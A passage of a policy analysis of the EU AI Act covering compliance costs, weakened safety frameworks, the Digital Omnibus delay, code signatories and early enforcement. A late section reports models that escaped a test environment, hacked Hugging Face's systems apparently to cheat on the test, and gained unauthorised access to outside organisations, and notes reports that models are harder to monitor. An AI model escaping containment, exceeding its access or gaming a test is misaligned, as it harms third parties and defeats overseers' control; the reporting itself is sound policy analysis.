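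Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a rougher estimate for the safety rules in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He expected that a large company that already managed its major risks reasonably well would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. Based on The Future Society's figures for San Francisco salaries, these three would cost about €825,000 a year. He made one exception, for a performance indicator that tied engineering hours on certain safety tests to 75% of those on the company's largest other project. He thought this could force companies to nearly double their engineering staff. The chairs later deleted the indicator.

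Estimates of the burden can differ widely, as they did for a US proposal. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting by developers of advanced models, which it estimated would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade associations called this much too low. One executive, who runs a payments company, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also cites a government audit which found that officials often relied on personal judgement for such estimates and had few ways to check them.

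No one therefore seems to have a sound estimate of what the final rules cost the developers of the most capable models. The Future Society and Brundage both estimate roughly a million euros, one per model and the other per year. That is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, even if the estimates are off by a factor of five.

Delay could cost more than the paperwork. At a 10% annual cost of capital, leaving a €457 million investment idle for four weeks would cost about €3.5 million, over three times the total compliance cost in the table. This estimate is pessimistic, because the company can use the chips for its next model in the meantime and let outside evaluators work alongside its own testers.

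### Why the same work weighs more on a small developer

Suppose, as an illustration, that documentation costs €300,000 whatever the model. That is 0.3% of the cost of a €100 million training run and 15% of the cost of a €2 million one. At the same chip price as before, and treating a euro as a dollar, the larger run would use about 7 × 10^25 operations and the smaller about 1.4 × 10^24, so only the larger passes the 10^25 threshold.

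The smaller developer therefore does not have to write a safety framework, hire external evaluators or report serious incidents to the AI Office. Adding the €1.05 million or so that The Future Society assumed for evaluating a model trained with 10^26 operations brings the larger developer's compliance costs to 1.35% of its training budget. The smaller one still pays 15%, so the additional duties narrow the gap, but it remains large.

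The illustration probably overstates the smaller developer's burden, though. The GPAI Code's documentation form consists largely of numbers, tick boxes and short descriptions, and a developer can reuse much of its copyright policy for the next model. If compliance costs €30,000, the share falls to 1.5%. The open-source exemption can lower it further.

### What leading companies already did

The added cost of a rule also depends on what a company would have done without it. CEPS subtracts such "business-as-usual" work from its estimates. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected the evidence needed to do the same for the safety chapter. They took the measures in the third draft's 16 safety commitments and searched for matching passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic,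 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards, which are the reports companies publish with a new model.

For most of the measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the chapter, and the Ada Lovelace Institute also thought that the third draft largely drew on existing practices and promises. It is weaker evidence about cost, because a relevant passage may promise less than the measure requires, and five companies are fewer than half of the sample. Stelling and colleagues also say that they were not assessing legal compliance.

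Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, argued that the rules "reflect what many companies already do". They added that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, had acknowledged that the code largely matched best practice. Caroli had worked on the Act in Parliament, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. By contrast, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It pointed especially to the duty to define acceptable risk in advance, which hardly any company had done.

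Both can be right, because most of the activities had a precedent at some company, but no company did all of them, and few had committed to what they would do if a test went badly.

The clearest evidence of these gaps came in December 2025 from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

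| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed before, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. Seven had nothing on internal audit. The safety chapter, with its preset risk tiers and assigned responsibilities, probably demands the most new work in these areas.

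The researchers scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practices, against a benchmark drawn from older and more dangerous industries. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company meets 18% of the EU code. The combined score of 54% is more useful for judging feasibility, because at least one company had already made each of the commitments behind it. Governance has the largest gap and should be the cheapest to improve. Appointing a risk officer, for example, costs a large developer one salary and needs no scientific breakthrough.

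### A promise that the company can rewrite

If developers already do most of what the chapter requires, the extra work is modest. But a legal duty removes a company's option to drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, for instance when a competitor is about to overtake the company. Estimates of staff hours don't include this loss of flexibility, which may explain why companies resist rules that resemble their own policies.

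Companies do use the option. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the removal. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of progress, from its threshold for automated AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

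The 75% figure excludes new commitments, of which Zhu counted 173. When those are included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened the frameworks.

When companies had published an account of a revision, outsiders could not have identified 64% of the material changes from it. The figure falls to 30% on a more lenient count, which accepts a vague reference to the type of commitment. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%), but Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. He used Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the lenient figure is safer.

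This makes it harder to subtract the work companies would do anyway. Outside access to models would have counted as existing practice under OpenAI's earlier framework, but much less clearly under the later one. The EU rule would then seem to cost more, even though only the company's promise had changed.

Signatories to the GPAI Code may change their frameworks, but they must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a record of how and why the framework changed. Zhu considers this insufficient, because a company can satisfy it by describing the changes in general terms without listing each one. Part of the burden is no longer unique to Europe. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify material changes within 30 days.

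### Late releases in Europe

If the model rules were very burdensome, developers would probably release models late in the EU or not at all. Heidrich (2025), in *The EU's AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork*, predicts that external evaluation will delay launches, but gives no example of a launch it has delayed. The best-known cases of late or withheld releases date from before August 2025, when the model rules began to apply, and most appear to result from other laws.

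Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, months after launching it in the US. Ireland's data protection authority had said Google had not given it enough information, and the AI Act was still a draft.

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Customers in the EU could use the features on Macs from that October, about five months before they reached iPhones. The competition law covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two.

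Meta's decision is harder to interpret. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment in Europe. Axios reported that Meta's problem was training on Europeans' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta's release of its largest text model, Llama 3.1 405B, in Europe supports this. Meta had trained that model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the systemic-risk threshold, and the withheld multimodal models were much smaller. If Meta had mainly feared the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, it would have had more reason to withhold Llama 3.1 405B.

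OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the following February. The launch also excluded Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply but privacy laws resemble the EU's.

Companies may have held these products back partly in anticipation of the AI Act. But the uncertainty about privacy law was real. In a staff paper on its wider digital reforms, the European Commission lists unclear rules on using personal data to develop AI among the problems that businesses and others had raised. The Commission proposed to confirm that developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent, except where another law requires consent, as the Digital Markets Act does for some uses of data by the largest platforms. A company such as Meta could therefore face an obstacle that a smaller developer does not, even without the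 AI Act.

Bonefeld-Dahl's stories of abandoned projects involve the same mixture of laws. In one, a manufacturer gave up on a safety camera that could tell people from animals after listing everything it would have to do to comply. The camera would probably have been a high-risk system under the AI Act, but one item on the list, a data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR. In her other example, employees of a car company build 300 small AI apps a week, and she fears that each could count as a new generative AI model. That is very unlikely under the Commission's guidelines, because employees who build an app on an existing model normally don't train a model.

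## When did objections change the law itself?

So far, companies' objections have changed the AI Act itself only once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026. Its main concession was to give providers of high-risk AI systems more time to comply, because the technical standards they had expected to follow were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models gained much less.

### From consultation to law in ten months

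The Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital laws on 16 September 2025, two and a half months after European chief executives asked for a pause. The call stayed open until 14 October, according to the European Commission's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission published its proposal 36 days later, on 19 November.

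Maria Niestadt (2026) describes the next steps in a briefing for the European Parliament. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two responsible committees approved theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament voted on 26 March, and negotiations then took only six weeks. The European Commission welcomed the agreement on 7 May (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026).

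The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The deadline probably helped members of Parliament who wanted something in return for the delay, because the rules would have applied on schedule if the talks had failed.

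### What were companies waiting for?

Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems are short and general. For example, the data used to train a hiring tool must be "sufficiently representative". A standard can specify which groups to compare, which tests to run and what records to keep.

The European Commission asks the standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards. A joint committee of experts drafts them, and national standards organisations comment and vote. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act accurately and, if so, lists it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this listing.

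The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2026, the month the rules were to begin. The bodies adopted the first standard, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it began to apply. In May, the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had only reached the enquiry stage, in which national members comment. So on 2 August 2026, a provider of a hiring tool had no standard that would give it the presumption.

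### Why the standards were late

The Commission's timetable was part of the problem. It requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, and the committee had only about nine months to work from the final text before the first deadline. The standards were also the first of their kind, and the committee had to agree on technically difficult questions.

Companies share some responsibility for the delay, because they send many of the experts who write standards. ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standardisation and takes part in the AI work, complained of inefficient management and of "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them, but did not say who was responsible. A group that later complained to the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.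 This does not prove that companies deliberately delayed the work, but it weakens any claim that regulators alone caused the delay.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they could skip the final vote if the enquiry had a positive result, in which case they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A company that found a mistake in the draft might therefore have to wait for that version to see it corrected.

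### Were missing standards a good reason for delay?

Standards are voluntary, as ANEC pointed out, and the Act's duties apply without them. A provider of a hiring tool can read the requirements, test its system and document the results. But without a standard it bears more legal risk, because an authority may later disagree with its methods, and it may have to redo the work when the standard comes out. So for most systems in sensitive areas, compliance was still possible, and the objection was about cost and uncertainty.

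The objection is stronger for AI in regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Act, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can write itself) covering all the high-risk requirements. Without either, a manufacturer needs an outside testing body, and governments were late setting up the system for approving those bodies. But the rules for such products were not due to apply until August 2027.

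The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanying the proposal shows that many businesses shared the concern. In one consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the timeline for high-risk systems, given the missing standards and guidance. Smaller firms in a separate panel had somewhat different worries: 30% were unsure which rules applied to them, and 18% mentioned access to standards, guidance or other compliance tools.

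The Commission's estimate of the extra cost is less convincing. It asked companies that had joined the AI Pact, a scheme for preparing early for the Act, how much more compliance would cost without standards:

| Expected increase | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13.33% |
| 20–50% | 26.67% |
| No figure given | The rest, about 40% |

From this the Commission estimated an average increase of 34%. The same number results from counting the top group at 80%, the next two at their midpoints, and the companies that gave no figure at zero:

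0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 34.

The Commission applied this to yearly costs of €200 million to €600 million and expected the delay to save €68 million to €204 million each year. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages are consistent with only 15 or 30 companies answering this question, of which 9 or 18 would have given a figure. Those companies were guessing about rules that did not yet apply, and they had an interest in giving a high number. But the average counts companies that gave no figure as zero, which lowers it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

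### What companies asked for and what they got

| Subject | Industry's request | Proposal of November 2025 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, originally due 2 August 2026 | Delay, with fixed dates or a link to standards | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is available; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, originally due 2 August 2027 | The same | Twelve months after confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
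| Marking output from systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | CCIA Europe: six months more than proposed | Until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | A less vague duty | Commission and governments encourage it instead | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Mid-sized firms | Simpler compliance for smaller companies | Some of the relief for small firms | Similar relief, including lower maximum fines |
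| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Fewer supervisors | AI Office supervises systems built on a provider's own model, and AI in very large platforms | The same, with exceptions and detailed powers to inspect and fine |
| Registering systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | No registration | No registration | Simpler registration |
| AI in machinery | Rules in the law for that sector | Not transferred | Transferred to the machinery law |

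Industry groups disagreed on how the delay should work. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates; SME United, which represents small firms, wanted dates that depended on standards and guidance; and telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation for the member states, sets out the mixture of these approaches that the Commission had proposed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that enough support was available, the rules for hiring tools would have applied from 1 July. Under the adopted law, they apply from 2 December 2027, regardless of when the standards are ready.

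The extra time for marking had a separate technical reason. Businesses told the Commission that adding marking to systems already in use was expensive and difficult. This is plausible for companies that depend on another firm's model for a watermark, but less convincing for a large developer, which can mark its own image generator's output without retraining the model. The Marking Code was also late. A provider that waited for the final text would have had 53 days to comply under the original deadline, but had 175 under the new one.

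The Commission proposed six months, which the Council supported, while Parliament's committees wanted three. The final law gives four months, compared with the year CCIA Europe had asked for. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August got no extra time.

Businesses objected to the AI literacy duty, saying that nobody knew what a "sufficient" level of knowledge was and that authorities could interpret the word as they liked. The Commission expected removing the duty to save businesses €222.75 million a year, between half and three-quarters of all the savings it predicted from the proposal. But legislators kept a softer duty on companies, so the estimate no longer fits the law.

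The dispute over registration involved far less money. The Commission had calculated that no longer having to register exempt systems would save about 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 in total, based on two and a half hours of work at €40 an hour. Civil-society groups wanted to keep registration because providers decide for themselves that their systems are exempt, and a public entry lets others notice doubtful decisions. The Council and Parliament both restored registration in a simpler form.

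Manufacturers had more success in changing the law. In March 2026 several business organisations asked legislators to deal with AI in regulated products through the laws for each sector. The Digital Omnibus does this for machinery, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus also excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless a failure would endanger people. The Commission had planned to clarify the term "safety component" in guidelines.

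The relief for mid-sized firms covers companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits, so Mistral is too large to benefit. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking the marking rules falls from €15 million to €3 million.

### What went against companies

The law adds two bans that the Commission had not proposed. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

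These bans cover general image generators as well as specialised "nudification" apps. The provider of a general generator breaks the law if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification. Examples of safeguards in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. The rule is harder to apply to open models, because the law does not define how much retraining by users counts as "significant".

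Companies had asked for fewer supervisors, and the change in the law gave them a more powerful one, the AI Office. It now supervises ChatGPT, for instance, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the model behind it. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as critical infrastructure and AI that banks and the police provide. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. The European Commission expected the office to supervise at least 230 systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more on large platforms, and asked for 53 extra staff. Leaving the work to national authorities would have required at least 117.

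### Did the law change the duties on models?

The Digital Omnibus did not change the duties for AI models in Articles 53 and 55. Legislators granted only one of the two pauses that the chief executives had requested, delaying the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months instead of two years.

Missing standards would have been a poor argument for changing these duties, because developers already had a code to follow.

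Two smaller changes do affect model developers. One lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct harmful bias in a model. Businesses wanted to be able to do this whenever "necessary", but the law allows it only when "strictly necessary" and adds safeguards. The change removes one legal obstacle to testing for the kind of discrimination disputed during the drafting of the GPAI Code, but it doesn't require developers to test for it.

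The second change adds a burden. A company that supplies a component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The article that requires this now names AI models, and the law adds fines for violating it. A developer whose model ends up in a hiring tool may therefore have to give the tool's provider more than the GPAI Code requires.

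### The case for and against the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that starting on time would have made companies pay twice, once to interpret the Act themselves and again to adapt to the standards. National authorities were not ready either, so a company that wanted advice on whether its system was high-risk might have had nobody to ask. The Commission accepted that a delay would postpone benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because starting on time might be unworkable or extremely costly.

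Consumer and civil-rights groups opposed a delay. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) said that calls to "stop the clock" must be rejected "out of hand". ANEC warned that a delay would show that slow technical work can hold up the EU's rules. Others told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The delay also penalises companies that had already invested, since their competitors can now go longer without doing so.

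The delay also covers duties that hardly depend on technical standards. For example, employers that use a high-risk system at work must tell the affected employees. They don't need a technical standard to do this, so legislators could have let this duty begin in August 2026.

Some of the effects will outlast the delay. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays broadly the same. Under the original date, only tools on sale before August 2026 would have had this exemption. Providers of frequently updated software will probably lose it eventually, but a stable product could keep it for years. Systems intended for public authorities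 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The missing standards justified some delay, especially for AI in products that would otherwise need an outside testing body, but not postponing every high-risk duty by the same amount or permanently exempting more systems from the rules.

### Changing a law compared with changing a code

| | GPAI Code | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Thirteen independent experts | The Commission, then Parliament and Council |
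| Who votes | Nobody votes on individual clauses; the Commission and AI Board assess the whole code | Parliament and Council can amend any clause, and both must approve the result |
| What the public can see | Three drafts and general explanations | Replies to the call for evidence, the proposal, a staff paper, both institutions' positions and the votes in Parliament |
| Time from first call to result | 345 days | 314 days to entry into force |

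Companies seeking changes had a more open process for the law than for the code. It is public, for instance, that Parliament's committees, not the Council, wanted to shorten the extra time for marking. But the final negotiations were private, and the only reason given in the recital on marking is that providers need reasonable time to adapt, with no explanation of why four months are enough.

The change to the law also took slightly less time than the code, which is unusual. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Legislators hurried in 2026 because the August deadline was close and most of them already supported a delay. An objection to a single line in a documentation form would hardly have received the same attention.

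A change in the law is harder to undo than a change in a code. The AI Office can have a code revised without asking Parliament, but if the remaining standards are late again, only another law can move the date of 2 December 2027.

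## What happens when a developer refuses to sign, or enforcement begins?

Companies must comply with the AI Act, but signing a code is voluntary. This gave the largest developers some bargaining power while the chairs were drafting the GPAI Code. The Commission wanted a common method of compliance that its staff could check. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had all refused to sign, the Commission's staff would have had to examine a different method at each company, and the code would have covered mainly firms with less capable models.

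The threat of refusing to sign was strongest when several companies made it together, and when they made it before the text was published on 10 July 2025. After that, companies could no longer negotiate over the text and could only accept or refuse each of its three chapters. A company that refused alone would mostly make its own compliance harder.

Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* that Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not decided whether to sign a day after the code was published. CCIA Europe, whose members are large, mainly American digital companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, claimed that without improvements signatories would "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". BSA, the software association, was friendlier and praised the protection of trade secrets.

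### Who signed, and what reasons did they give?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European companies that had asked for a pause two weeks earlier. He did not name any measure that Meta was technically unable to carry out.

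Kaplan had a point about scope, since the code requires independent evaluators in cases where Article 55 only requires an evaluation. His argument about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act's short, general duties, but with less guidance on what the AI Office will accept.

xAI said at the end of July that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI thus accepted by far the most demanding chapter and refused the two lighter ones, which suggests that it cared more about copyright and disclosure than about the amount of work.

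The companies that signed the whole code gave different reasons:

- Mistral AI and OpenAI were the first large developers to commit themselves, within days of publication. Mistral had asked for a two-year pause only a week before the code came out. OpenAI combined its announcement with a call for Europe to do more to help companies build AI.
- Anthropic said on 21 July that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible as the technology changed.
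- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that his company would probably sign once it had read the documents.
- Google signed with the most reservations. Besides the exposure of trade secrets, it warned against departures from EU copyright law and anything that slowed approvals.

The European Commission still lists 21 signatories of the whole code. Many are smaller European firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave, LINAGORA and Pleias. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are still not on the list. Meta did sign the provider section of the Marking Code in 2026, so it does not reject codes in general.

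### What must a company do if it stays out?

A non-signatory has to tell the AI Office what it has done to comply and explain why that is enough. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

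This limits what a company gains by refusing to sign. Suppose a non-signatory uses only its own staff to test a model for cyberattack risks. A signatory would need independent evaluators unless an exception applied. The non-signatory may argue that its internal team is equally good, but it has to show this measure by measure against the code it refused to sign.

Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have published a gap analysis, though they may have sent one to the AI Office, which does not have to release it. Their published safety frameworks only partly show how their measures compare with the code. Meta's February 2025 framework, for instance, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation or loss of control, which the code also requires signatories to address.

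CCIA Europe's claim that signatories are worse off is therefore doubtful. Signatories take on detailed commitments that the Act does not list. In return, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code. It also promised not to treat early signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to carry them out, and gave cybersecurity work as an example. The Commission made no such promise to companies that did not sign.

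### How do the talks continue after signing?

Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. It met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. According to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about how released models are used could supplement pre-release tests. The meeting also covered what companies disclose about web crawling and rights reservations.

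Both subjects were disputed during the drafting. A company that cannot see how customers use its model can now raise the problem with the officials who will judge its monitoring. This helps work out practical details, but, as with the provider workshops, rightsholders and civil-society groups have no obvious way to take part. If a company and officials agree on how to read a vague measure, that could matter as much as changing its wording.

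The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so each revision will give them back some of the bargaining power they had in 2025. The AI Office can avoid part of that negotiation by issuing guidance, which needs no signatures.

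### The dispute over inspections and fines

The Commission also had to write procedural rules for inspecting models and fining their providers, and it published a draft for feedback in the spring of 2026. This time its own officials wrote the text, so companies were not asked to sign it.

CCIA Europe (2026) sent detailed objections in April. The main ones fared as follows in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026):

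| Subject | Draft, as CCIA Europe described it | CCIA Europe's request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Access to a model | Source code, weights and whatever employees can reach | Only as a last resort, and normally through the ordinary programming interface | The same kinds of access, if appropriate to the aims of the evaluation |
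| Records of the Commission's access | The company may have to disable and remove them | Delete | The company may have to disable them, as far as the evaluation requires |
| Outside experts | No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object | Companies may submit reasoned observations |
| Emergency measures before proceedings open | Allowed | Delete, or at least hear the company first | Allowed |
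| Reopening a closed case | At any time | Only with significant new evidence | Allowed, with a list of example grounds |

The new deadline is exactly halfway between the draft deadline and the shortest one CCIA Europe had asked for. Companies got less on experts than the table may suggest, because the Commission can dismiss an expert in response to a company's observations only if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the person does not meet the criteria.

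Companies normally log every connection to a model because the logs help them detect theft. CCIA Europe argued that switching the logs off for evaluators would conflict with the Act's own cybersecurity duty. But a company that can read the evaluators' questions can also train its model to do well on them. An evaluator who only sends questions through an interface can do little damage without a log, whereas unlogged access to the model's weights would be dangerous. A company could also record who connected and when, without recording the questions and answers. The final wording could allow this, although the Commission decides how much logging has to stop.

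CCIA Europe also called emergency measures potentially "technically unworkable", especially for open-source models. Recalling copies that people have already downloaded is unworkable, but the Commission can still stop the developer from distributing more. CCIA Europe's stronger, legal objection was that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, and an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act lacks. But the Act already lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A court might see the emergency measures as a faster use of that power, or it might object that the company gets no hearing first.

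Some respondents did not want the draft weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the legal certainty the regulation would bring. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

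The Commission normally begins by asking a company for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or take the model off the market. Before fining the company, it must open formal proceedings, send the company preliminary findings, and consider the reply.

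| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information |
| October | The Commission confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies have received requests |
| November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both companies are in preparation |

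The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission contacted more than 30 companies in its first round, so the unit had roughly one official for each company.

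Until then, supervision had been "very cooperative", Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw this from the companies' side. The AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready, and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with each chapter. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

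In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave to external evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Some of them had not published a training-data summary, and others had ignored informal questions.

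Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, so a missing summary is not always an infringement, but the duty had already applied to newer models for a year.

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding. None of the replies is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company said that something was technically infeasible.

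### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Commission officials reacted before their new powers began. They said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

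*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

In November, the Commission asked more specific questions: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

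That last question shows how the role of a feasibility objection has changed. During drafting, a developer could say that monitoring was difficult and ask the chairs for a softer measure. Once the duty binds, the company has to explain that difficulty and take it into account before releasing the model. Virkkunen was blunter in an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She thought that companies' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

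The Commission has still been patient, starting with informal contacts before sending requests. By 6 December it had not announced any model evaluations, restrictions or fines under the model rules. The Future Society, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders in an open letter to support using all these powers if necessary. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend largely on companies' own reports.

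OpenAI and Anthropic are the first companies known to face such questions, even though both signed the code. The incidents are enough to explain the Commission's interest, so the questions do not prove CCIA Europe right that signing puts companies at a disadvantage.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

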